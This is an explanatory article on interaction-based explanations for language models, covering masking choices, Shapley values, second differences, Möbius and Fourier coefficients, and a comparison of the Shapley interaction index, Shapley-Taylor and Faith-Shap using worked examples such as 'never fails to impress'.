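# Interaction explanations between tokens and spans in language models

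## Single-token highlights and what they leave out

Highlights, the more common way to explain a language model's output, score each word of the input separately. Interaction explanations score pairs or groups of words to show which parts of a text influenced the output together. Typical cases are double negatives, idioms, and any task in which the model has to compare two texts. Many experiments with interaction explanations use small classifiers, which read a text and return a label, but researchers now also apply the methods to large models that generate text.

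A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and different models split words differently. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s" while Qwen3-8B reads it as a single token, so they score whole words. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which marks the words that make a prompt unsafe, instead scores the pieces of each word and then adds up their scores. In the examples below, every word counts as one token. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens, ideally a phrase with a meaning of its own, such as "two women".

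Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use attention to let one word affect the processing of another. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. For each token, an attention head computes weights over the other tokens and mixes their numbers in those proportions. When a head updates "fails" in "never fails to impress", it may put a large weight on "never", and from then on the numbers for "fails" carry information about both words. Many heads in many layers repeat this operation, so words are unlikely to affect the output separately. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) warns against taking the attention weights themselves as the explanation, because they may not correlate with the model's output.

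### Masking and the value function

The most direct way to test whether a word mattered is to remove it and run the model again. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024) does this with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" and a version of the small language model BERT that was fine-tuned to judge sentiment. The full sentence scores +0.98, or strongly positive. Masking "never" lowers the score to −0.96.

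Masking means removing or replacing some parts of the input to see how the output changes. The value function f(S) is the model's output, as one number, when only the parts in the set S remain. Most scores in this field are calculated from f(S), so they depend on how researchers construct it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods can each be described by three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effects. The first two choices determine f(S).

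Qin and colleagues measure the behaviour by converting the probability p that the model generates the correct answer to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent, 3 to about 95 percent, and −2 to about 12 percent.

Removing a token is harder, because a sentence with a token missing is no longer an ordinary sentence. Some models have a special mask token to fill the gap, but *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that not every model has one. Plain deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that read tables, gives the example of "Age: 50", where deleting the "5" leaves "Age: 0", an absurd value that may cause errors unrelated to the importance of age. The method therefore removes the whole field at once.

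*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives a more principled definition of f(S) as the average output over all inputs that agree with the parts in S. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a realistic model, so the paper approximates it, for instance by treating the parts of the input as independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticise both the exact average and the approximation. TheExact average requires a great deal of extra modelling of how the inputs depend on each other, and the approximation feeds the model combinations that were not in its training data, where its outputs may have little to do with what it learned. This is a real concern with text. Two researchers who explain the same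 sentence and the same model can get different scores because they filled in the missing parts differently.

### An example with three words

As an invented example, suppose a sentiment model reads "never fails to impress". A researcher keeps "to" in place, masks the other three words in every possible combination, and records the log-odds of a positive label for each.

| Words kept | f(S) | Probability of "positive" |
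|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| never | −1 | 27% |
| fails | −2 | 12% |
| impress | 3 | 95% |
| never, fails | 1 | 73% |
| never, impress | −2 | 12% |
| fails, impress | −2 | 12% |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 95% |

"Never" and "fails" are each negative alone but positive together. Adding just one of them to "impress", a favourable word, makes an unfavourable phrase. This hypothetical model has evidently learned something about double negatives.

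### The Shapley value

A highlight has to compress the eight rows into three numbers. The best-known way to do so comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide the earnings of a team among its members. The Shapley value of a token is its average marginal effect over all orders in which the tokens can be added to an empty input. For a token i in a set N of tokens it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

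The bracket is the change in output when token i joins the tokens in S. The fraction in front is the share of all token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i.

Three words have six orders. "Never" comes first in two of them, and each time it moves the output from 0 to −1. In the order "fails, never, impress" it moves the output from −2 to 1, an effect of 3. In the order "impress, never, fails" it moves the output from 3 to −2, an effect of −5. In each of the two orders where it comes last, it moves the output from −2 to 3, an effect of 5. The six effects add up to 6, so their average, the Shapley value of "never", is 1. The same procedure gives 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress".

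The three scores add up to 3, the output for the full text (the output for the empty text is 0 here). Shapley scores always add up to the difference between these two outputs, which is a large part of their appeal. Kumar and colleagues list the other properties that, together with this one, only the Shapley value satisfies. Tokens with the same effect in every context get the same score, a token that never changes the output gets zero, and when two value functions are added together, their scores add too. They note that game theorists have called this last condition mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the others. The Shapley value is also unique only for a given f(S), so its uniqueness doesn't determine how to mask tokens.

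Some highlights that use the Shapley name do not use the exact formula. *TabSHAP* samples some of the masked inputs and subtracts the average output without a field from the average output with it, which it describes as a proxy. Applied to all eight rows of the table, this calculation gives 0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1 for "impress". "Fails" reverses the meaning of the phrase but scores 0, purely because of how the method summarises the rows. Such shortcuts are needed because the number of masked inputs doubles with every token and passes a million at twenty.

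### Two models, one highlight

A highlight based on exact Shapley values scores "never" at 1, "fails" at 0.5 and "impress" at 1.5. A user would probably conclude that the model treats "fails" as a mildly positive word. But "fails" alone moves the output to −2, and its score of 0.5 is the correct average of effects that range from −5 to 5 across the six orders.

Suppose a second model adds fixed weights of 1 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress", and does not account for negation. Its output for the full text is also 3, and its Shapley values are the weights themselves, so its highlight is identical to the first model's. Masking "never" lowers the second model's output from 3 to 2, which is still positive, but lowers the first model's output from 3 to −2, a difference that readers could not predict from the highlight.

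The highlight in effect describes the first model as if it were this second one. Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a simple model that adds a constant and one score for each part that is present, and they require it to match the original model on the complete input. Here the second model matches the first on the complete input and the empty input, but on none of the six rows in between.

The problem also arises outside language. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares two formulas, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃. When all three inputs equal 1, both formulas give 3, and every input gets a Shapley value of 1 in both. But if x₂ rises to 2, the first formula gives 4 and the second gives 5. The paper's other example is an invented admissions rule that computes g + d − 2gd from an applicant's gender (g) and department (d), each coded as 1 or −1, and admits the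 applicant if the result is above zero. For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, the result is 0, a rejection, and both Shapley values are also 0. Yet if that applicant's gender were different, the result would be 2 and the rule would admit them. The effect of gender alone and its effect in combination with the department cancel in the average, so a highlight based on these values would not show that the rule discriminates.

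The Shapley value is still a consistent way to divide a total, and if a model's effects add up, the division also describes the model well. But a highlight doesn't show whether they do. For the real review of the actress, Kang and colleagues judge the Shapley values of single words less informative than scores for groups of words, which show the positive effect that "never" and "fails" have together in BERT.

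### Comparing two texts

Highlights suit sentiment classification because many reviews contain words that are positive or negative on their own. Other tasks consist almost entirely of comparing two texts. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The form of fact checking considered here is similar, in that the model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

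*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) illustrates the point with the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking". The correct label, contradiction, depends on the relation of "women" to "men" and of "running" to "walking", not on any single word. For example, "men" conflicts with this premise but would fit a premise about two men.

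*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) distinguishes three forms of explanation for inputs of this kind. The table shows what each form might pick out as most important in the example, and how many candidates it chooses from.

| Form | What receives a score | Likely top items | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token explanation | one token | women; men; running; walking | 8 |
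| Token-pair explanation | one token from each sentence | women–men; running–walking | 16 |
| Span-pair explanation | one span from each sentence | two women–two men; are running–are walking | 100 |

A token explanation leaves the reader to work out which words belong together, while a token-pair explanation shows the pairs. Pairing takes no effort with four plain English words, and most people will match "women" with "men" without noticing that they supplied the match themselves. The pairs are much less obvious when a dozen words are highlighted in a paragraph of evidence.

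The main argument for spans is readability. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, discusses a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, in which a token-pair method might link "USA" with "California". The link is accurate enough as a clue, but it is hard to see what it contributes to the verdict. A span-pair explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County", which is recognisably a step in an argument. However, using spans requires a larger search. A four-word sentence contains ten runs of neighbouring words, hence the 100 candidates in the table, and the number grows quickly with length. Ray Choudhury and colleagues avoid scoring every candidate by building spans from token pairs with the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds tightly connected groups in a graph.

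The definitions vary a little between works. Sun and colleagues count only pairs that span the two parts of the input, whereas Sun also gives a more general definition in which any two tokens can form a pair. The narrower definition would exclude "never" and "fails" because they are in the same sentence.

### What makes an explanation good

Researchers judge all three forms by several standards, and an explanation can meet one but fail another. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, which researchers commonly test by removing the parts that the explanation names. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people. Usefulness is whether it helps someone achieve a goal, such as predicting the model's outputs or deciding when to rely on them.

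Suppose an NLI model has learned to ignore the premise and guess the label from the hypothesis alone. An explanation that links "two women" with "two men" would then be false, even though it would look right to nearly every reader.

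## What counts as an interaction

Two tokens interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In the invented example "never fails to impress", "never" lowers the log-odds of a positive label by 1 when it is the only word kept, but raises them by 3 when "fails" is also present. The difference between these effects, 3 − (−1) = 4, is the size of the interaction.

### The second difference

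For two tokens i and j, and a set S of other tokens that stay in place, the calculation is

$$\Delta_{ij}f(S) = f(S+i+j) - f(S+i) - f(S+j) + f(S)$$

where S+i means S with i added. This is a difference between two differences, hence the name second difference. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call it a discrete derivative. If it is positive, the presence of one token increases the marginal effect of the other, and if it is negative, it decreases it. At zero the two effects simply add up.

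For "never" and "fails", the formula gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4 with "impress" masked and 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10 with it present. So even in this tiny model, how strongly two words interact depends on the third. For the other two pairs, the sign changes too. "Never" and "impress" score −4 with "fails" masked and 2 with it present, while "fails" and "impress" score −3 with "never" masked and 3 with it present. Averaging over both contexts would give "fails" and "impress" a score of 0, which would wrongly suggest that they don't interact.

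*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines interactions for sets of any size. A function contains an interaction among some inputs if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of those inputs. For a pair of tokens, this means that the second difference is nonzero in at least one context. Checking every context is impractical for long texts, since a pair in a 20-token sentence already has 262,144 of them. The paper's detector checks only two, one with all the other tokens present and one with all of them masked, and averages the squared differences so that opposite signs can't cancel. "Fails" and "impress" then score 9 instead of 0. This shortcut assumes that mixtures of real and masked words rarely create interactions of their own. Shapley interaction scores instead take a weighted average over all contexts.

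### Möbius coefficients

Instead of averaging over contexts, one can give every set of tokens its own number. The Möbius coefficient of a set, also called the Harsanyi dividend, is the effect that is left after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T)$$

In the example, the output for the empty text is 0, so the coefficient of each single word is its output, which is −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 3 for "impress". The coefficient of each pair is the pair's output minus the sum of its two single-word coefficients. The output for "never" and "fails" together is 1, so their pair coefficient is 1 − (−3) = 4. In the same way, the coefficient is −2 − 2 = −4 for "never" and "impress", and −2 − 1 = −3 for "fails" and "impress". The output for the full text is 3. The single-word coefficients sum to 0 and the pair coefficients sum to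 −3, so the coefficient of the three words together is 3 − 0 − (−3) = 6.

The coefficient of a pair is therefore its second difference with everything else masked. The 6 is how much each pair's second difference increases when the third word is unmasked: from 4 to 10, from −4 to 2 and from −3 to 3.

A coefficient counts only when every token in its set is present, which suits idioms. Qin and colleagues use "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" mean "beginner" only together. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) uses "take it easy", where masking any of the three words removes the meaning "calm down".

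A highlight merges these coefficients into one score per token. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains that Shapley values split each coefficient equally among the tokens in its set, so a token's score is the sum of its shares. For "fails" this gives −2 + 4/2 − 3/2 + 6/3 = 0.5, the harmless-looking score from the highlight.

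The coefficients of all subsets of S always add up to exactly f(S). Qin and colleagues treat this as a theoretical guarantee that interactions explain a model faithfully, but it follows from arithmetic and would hold for any eight numbers in the table, including random ones. Their evidence that a small share of the coefficients is enough is more informative. In the large language models they plot, the top 3 or 5 percent of interactions came close to reproducing the outputs for all masked versions of an input.

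### The Fourier expansion

There is a second way to write the same function. In the Fourier or parity expansion, every set of tokens T again has a coefficient, F(T), but this coefficient always counts. It enters with a plus sign if the text keeps an even number of the tokens in T and with a minus sign if it keeps an odd number:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T), \qquad F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

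Here n is the number of tokens. The table gives both sets of coefficients for the example.

| Set | Möbius | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| never | −1 | −0.25 |
| fails | −2 | 0 |
| impress | 3 | −0.5 |
| never, fails | 4 | 1.75 |
| never, impress | −4 | −0.25 |
| fails, impress | −3 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | 6 | −0.75 |

Both columns reproduce all eight outputs, but the largest interaction is among all three words in the Möbius column and between "never" and "fails" in the Fourier column. The Fourier coefficient for "never" and "fails" is large because the output tends to be high when the text has both words or neither, and low when it has just one. A pair's average second difference over all contexts is four times its Fourier coefficient, here 4 × 1.75 = 7, which is halfway between 4 and 10.

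Papers use the word "interaction" for both. Qin and colleagues mean coefficients of the Möbius type, while *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "interaction" and "Fourier coefficient" interchangeably.

The main practical argument for the Fourier version is that it is less sensitive to noise. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that small irregularities in the outputs stay small in Fourier coefficients, whereas Möbius coefficients can amplify them. Suppose there are ten tokens and every output has an independent random error of typical size 1. The Möbius coefficient of a pair combines four outputs and has an error of about 2, while the coefficient of all ten tokens together combines 1,024 outputs and has an error of about 32. The average second difference of a pair spreads its weight over all 1,024 outputs, so its error is only about 0.125. The drawback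 is that an average can hide a change of sign, as it does for "fails" and "impress".

### Fixed words and prompt templates

With large models, researchers usually mask only a small part of the prompt. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) selects 10 words per prompt and keeps the rest fixed, since even 10 words require 1,024 masked versions. For a pair of selected words, "everything else masked" then means that only the other eight are masked.

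Changes to that background can affect the scores a lot. Qin and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, such as which of four animals does not lay eggs, and made trivial changes to the template, like writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In this example, the coefficient of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the coefficient of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a template change altered a model's answer, about half of the larger interactions changed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

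The paper concludes that the models are unstable internally even when their answers don't show it. That may be right, but some of the instability could come from the measure. The paper finds that interactions among many words are the most sensitive, and accumulated errors would produce the same pattern. In either case, an interaction score describes a model on one prompt and may not hold if the wording changes.

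### Synergy and redundancy

If a fact-checking model reads two evidence sentences that state the same fact, either one might be enough to raise its output from 0 to 1, and the output would still be 1 with both present. The second difference is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the sentences interact by definition, even though a reader wouldn't say that the model combined them. Researchers call this redundancy, meaning that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In synergy, the joint effect is larger than that sum. Kang, Butler and colleagues found both signs of interaction when they explained how the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B described a photograph. The dog and its basketball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which they interpret as redundancy.

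The sign of an interaction doesn't always distinguish redundancy from synergy. If "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 2 and together lower it by 3, their second difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1. The words are largely redundant, but the difference is positive because they lower the score. The sign can also mislead when there are three copies of the same evidence. If any one copy raises the output by 1 and the others add nothing, the Möbius coefficients are 1 for each copy, −1 for each pair and +1 for all three, so the three-way coefficient is positive even though there is no synergy.

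When evidence is copied, it is more natural to say that the model needs at least one of the copies. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes OR interactions of this kind, which work like Möbius coefficients with the masked and unmasked states swapped. The calculation starts from the full text and measures how masking changes the output. Masking one of two copies changes nothing, and masking both lowers the output by 1, so a single OR effect of 1 replaces the three coefficients 1, 1 and −1. With three copies, it replaces seven coefficients. Qin and colleagues extract both kinds of interaction because the mixture gives a shorter list.

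### The scale of the output

If two words each add 2 to the log-odds of a positive label, starting from 0, the log-odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and their second difference is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and their second difference is about −0.28. The model is the same in both calculations, but the probability has little room left to rise after the first word. If the rest of the text is so negative that the log-odds start at −6, the same two words have a second difference of about +0.09 in probability.

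For generated text, researchers often use the logarithm of the probability. Kang, Butler and colleagues, for instance, measure the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer after masking. On a log-probability scale, the two words from the first case have a second difference of about −0.46. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a score of zero means that each word multiplies the probability by the same factor whether or not the other word is present.

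Epidemiologists face the same choice when they ask whether two risk factors act together. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) explains that the interaction term in a logistic regression, which works in log-odds, measures how far the joint effect departs from the product of the separate effects. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) reports a consensus in favour of measuring departures from the sum instead, and recommends a model that works directly in probabilities. Explanations of classifiers tend to use logits or log-odds, as Tsang and colleagues, Butler and colleagues and Qin and colleagues all do for classification or multiple-choice questions. A good reason to do so is that independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds. But a user who wants to know how much more confident two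 words made a model is probably thinking in probabilities.

Some interactions don't depend on the choice of output scale. "Never" lowers the output when "fails" is masked and raises it when "fails" is present. In probabilities, the second difference for the pair is 0.84 without "impress" and 1.67 with it. No order-preserving rescaling can turn this reversal into a sum of separate effects, so an interaction that reverses the direction of a word's effect is much safer to report than one that only changes its size.

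### Deleting, masking and substituting

A second difference uses four texts, three of them altered, so the method of removal matters even more than it does for a highlight. With the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", deleting, masking and replacing "women" are three different experiments. Deleting it gives "Two are running". Masking it leaves a gap for people of unknown gender. Replacing it with "men" removes the conflict over gender but leaves the one between "running" and "walking".

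Deleting, masking and substituting tokens all have technical drawbacks. Deletion shifts the positions of the later tokens, so *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks the model from attending to the removed token. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows an example in which deleting a token disturbed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it with a marker for an unknown word. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models, masks words that refer to a person's identity because substituting another identity would introduce a new attribute. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) objects to masking because BERT's mask token never appears while a classifier is being trained for its task, and averages over likely replacement words instead.

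Ren and colleagues use the function (x − 2)(y − 3), with inputs x = 3 and y = 4, to show how much interactions can depend on the values that replace masked inputs. If a masked x becomes 2 and a masked y becomes 3, the output is 0 unless both inputs are present, and the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1 for the pair. If both become 1 when masked, the pair gets 6, x gets −4, y gets −3 and the empty input gets 2, even though the function is the same. Ren and colleagues recommend the replacement values that produce the simplest explanation. This works for the formula, which has obvious neutral values, but a language model may have none, and its simplest explanation may not be the true one.

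Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested the choice of replacement on models whose correct interactions they knew. They trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to perfect accuracy on artificial languages. In one language, a string was valid if its brackets matched, so matching brackets should interact. They ranked pairs by a Shapley interaction score and rated the ranking on a scale where 1 means that the correct pair always came first and about 0.5 is chance. Replacing removed brackets with zeros gave 0.56, while replacing them with the other type of bracket gave 1.00. They also tested RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether sentences were grammatical. For this model, they counted a pair as correct if the grammar of the sentence linked its words directly. Zeros gave 0.75,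 better than a padding token, which gave 0.67, and better than words sampled from a corpus. A good replacement for one model may thus be a poor one for another, and it is hard to check the choice on ordinary text because the correct interactions are unknown.

### Co-occurrence, similarity, attention and direction

Two words can occur together constantly without interacting, because co-occurrence is a property of texts, while the second difference measures a model's behaviour. But some ways of masking can make co-occurrence look like interaction. Suppose a model adds 2 to its output for "Angeles" and ignores "Los", and a researcher replaces masked words with whatever usually appears there. If only "Los" remains, the replacement will almost always be "Angeles", so the output is about 2. The output is also 2 when "Angeles" alone or both words remain, and close to 0 when neither does. The second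 difference is therefore about −2, even though the model ignores "Los".

Words with similar meanings don't necessarily interact. "Excellent" and "superb" might each add 2 to the log-odds however many other compliments a review contains. A high attention weight doesn't guarantee an interaction either. It shows only that one head passed information from one token to another, and later layers may not use that information or may simply add its effect to those of other tokens.

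The second difference can't show one-way influence, because swapping i and j leaves it unchanged. *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions* (Masoomi, Hill and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score for each word given that another word is present. The score was tested on a recurrent neural network that judged the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". "Surprisingly" had no influence once "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. "Worst" and "awful" each made the other redundant.

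The second difference misses this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the output is 0 with neither word, 1 with "surprisingly" alone, and −4 with "worst", whether or not "surprisingly" is present. The second difference is −4 − 1 + 4 + 0 = −1. Each word's effect changes by −1 when the other is present, but the effect of "surprisingly" falls from 1 to 0, while the effect of "worst" goes from −4 to −5. The direction in such a score indicates which word's effect survives, not how information flows through the network.

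### Non-additivity and relations of meaning

The case for defining interactions by non-additivity is that it captures what a highlight leaves out. A model that responds to the combined meaning of "never fails" and a model that adds fixed weights for each word can have the same highlight, but their second differences will differ because the adding model's are all zero. The definition also needs no theory of grammar or meaning, so it can detect combinations that a linguist might not think to look for.

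Tsang and colleagues object that the interaction value is a poor measure of how a phrase influenced a prediction. They use non-additivity to detect an interaction, but then score the phrase by its whole effect when everything else is masked. In the example above, "bad" and "awful" get −3 instead of 1, and "never" and "fails" get 1 instead of 4. The whole effect is easier to understand, but it includes whatever the words would have contributed separately, so a phrase can have a large effect without any interaction inside it. An explanation could sensibly report both numbers.

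A harder problem is that people often mean a relation between the words' meanings when they speak of an interaction. A reader who links "women" in the premise with "men" in the hypothesis has recognised a contrast that doesn't depend on what the model does. Suppose a model's contradiction score is 3 if at least one conflicting pair is intact, either "women" and "men" or "running" and "walking", and 0 otherwise. On the full text, the second difference for "women" and "men" is 0, because the other conflict is enough by itself. It is also 0 for a model that predicts from the hypothesis alone. Masking "running" and "walking" distinguishes the two models, because the second difference for "women" and "men" then rises to 3 in the model that compares the texts and stays at 0 in the other.

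## Shapley interaction scores for pairs of tokens

In the invented example "never fails to impress", the second difference for "never" and "fails" is 4 with "impress" masked and 10 with it present. An explanation that lists pairs needs a single number for the two words. The usual solution is to average their second differences over all contexts, meaning all sets of other tokens that might stay in place:

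$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} w(|S|)\,\Delta_{ij}f(S)$$

Here N is the full set of n tokens, and the weight w depends only on how many other tokens are present. The weights over all contexts add up to 1. The Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all score pairs this way, but they use different weights and treat single tokens differently.

### The Shapley interaction index

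This is the oldest of the three. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs of players in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger groups in 1999. Its weights are

$$w(|S|) = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

These weights come from treating the two tokens as one unit, putting this unit and the remaining tokens in a random order, and taking the second difference with only the tokens before the unit in place. Every context size is then equally likely. In the example, "impress" comes before the unit half of the time, so "never" and "fails" score (4 + 10)/2 = 7. "Never" and "impress" score −1, and "fails" and "impress" score 0.

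The index keeps three conditions of the Shapley value: linearity (when value functions are added, so are their scores), symmetry (interchangeable tokens get the same scores) and the dummy condition (a token that never affects the output has no interactions). To single out this index, Grabisch and Roubens also needed the recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal the Shapley value of one token when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. With "fails" always present, the effects of "never" are 3 and 5, averaging 4. With "fails" always absent, they are −1 and −5, averaging −3. The difference is 7, which matches the pair's score.

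The score is therefore how much the highlight for "never" would change if "fails" were always kept in the text rather than always left out. The drawback is that the index does not satisfy efficiency, the rule that all the scores add up to the total change in output. The ordinary Shapley values already add up to the full output of 3, and the pair scores add another 6, so the total is 9.

### Shapley-Taylor

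Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restored efficiency and dropped the recursive axiom. For explanations that stop at pairs, each single token's score is simply its effect on an otherwise empty text. In the example these scores are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and 3 for "impress". The weights for pairs are

$$w(|S|) = \frac{2}{n}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}$$

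Shapley interaction scores also average over random orders, but the two tokens are now placed separately, and the context is the tokens that come before both. "Impress" comes before both "never" and "fails" in only a third of the orders, so their score is (4 + 4 + 10)/3 = 6. "Never" and "impress" get −2, and "fails" and "impress" get −1. The pair scores sum to 3 and the single-word scores to 0, which gives the required total of 3.

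Linearity, symmetry, the dummy condition and efficiency determine the Shapley value, but they allow several indices for pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add the interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if an effect appears only when all the words of some larger set are present, none of it goes to single words and all of it goes to pairs, or more generally to the largest groups that the explanation includes.

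### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues object that this neglects the single words, whose scores ignore everything that happens in longer texts. Their Faith-Shap index starts from a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose one tries to predict the output for every masked version of a text by adding up one score for each token that remains. With suitable weights on the masked versions, and with the full and empty texts reproduced exactly, the scores with the smallest squared error are the Shapley values. Faith-Shap adds pair scores to the same problem. It chooses a constant c, token scores b<sub>i</sub> and pair scores b<sub>ij</sub> to minimise

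$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl[f(S) - c - \sum_{i \in S} b_i - \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij}\Bigr]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The sum covers every text with some but not all of its tokens masked, and the fit must be exact for the full and empty texts. Faith-Shap is thus a constrained weighted least-squares fit. Its pair scores turn out to be averages of second differences too, with the weights

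$$w(|S|) = \frac{6\,(|S|+1)!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}$$

For three tokens, each of these weights is one half, so the pairs get 7, −1 and 0, as in the Shapley interaction index. The single tokens get −2, −3 and 2. All six scores add up to 3.

| | Shapley values and Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| fails | 0.5 | −2 | −3 |
| impress | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
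| never, fails | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| never, impress | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| fails, impress | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Faith-Shap gives "never" a score of −2, although "never" alone lowers the output by only 1, because the score is a coefficient in a formula that has to fit all the masked texts at once. This formula misses the true output by exactly 1 on each of the six partly masked texts, so its squared errors add up to 6. The Shapley-Taylor scores fit the three one-word texts exactly and miss the three two-word texts by 2 each, for a total of 12. A highlight of ordinary Shapley values has a total of 49. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including pairs, and much less from the choice between the two indices. Faith-Shap necessarily has the lowest total, because it is designed to minimise this error.

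### Where larger effects go

The indices differ because they score only single words and pairs, and each handles effects among three or more words in its own way. In the example, the Möbius coefficient of all three words is 6. The Shapley interaction index gives half of it to each pair, or 9 in total, which is why the scores add up to too much. Shapley-Taylor gives a third to each pair. Faith-Shap gives half to each pair and subtracts a sixth from each word. These last two indices both distribute exactly 6 and treat the three words alike, so efficiency and symmetry are not grounds for choosing between them. If a model had no effects among more than two words, all three indices would give every pair the same score.

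The differences grow with the size of the group. Suppose an output rises by 1 only when ten particular words are all present. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/45, for a total of 1. Faith-Shap gives each pair about 0.055 and each word about −0.145, and these scores together also add up to 1.

The table below lists the conditions that separate the indices. All three satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy condition.

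| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores add up to the output (efficiency) | no | yes | yes |
| Pair score is a change in Shapley value (recursive axiom) | yes | no | no |
| No larger effects in single-token scores (interaction distribution) | no | yes | no |
| Best weighted fit to masked texts | no | no | yes |

Each condition is reasonable, but each index gives poor results in some cases. Tsai and colleagues show this for Shapley-Taylor with a team of 11 people. One person working alone earns nothing. A larger team earns 1 per member, minus 0.2 for every pair of members because some pairs don't cooperate. A team of five earns 3, but the full team earns 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the actual values of 1 and −0.2. A language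 model whose output changes only when at least two words are present would cause the same problem.

The opposite example is a model in which three words each add 1 to the output, and all three together add a further 12. Shapley-Taylor scores each word at 1 and each pair at 4, which is easy to understand. Faith-Shap scores each pair at 6 and each word at −1, even though every word raises the output in every context. Dhamdhere and colleagues raise this objection against a modified Shapley interaction index, which subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each of its two tokens so that the scores add up to the correct total. For three words, the modified scores match those of Faith-Shap, so the objection applies to both.

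Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider a majority vote. Suppose a fact-checking model outputs 1 when at least two of three evidence sentences are present and 0 otherwise. For any two sentences, the second difference is 1 when the third is masked and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, even though no sentence alone makes the model output 1. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each sentence 0. Faith-Shap's formula gives each pair 0 and each sentence 1/3. These scores are the best fit using terms for single sentences and pairs, but a reader would conclude from them that the model just adds up its evidence.

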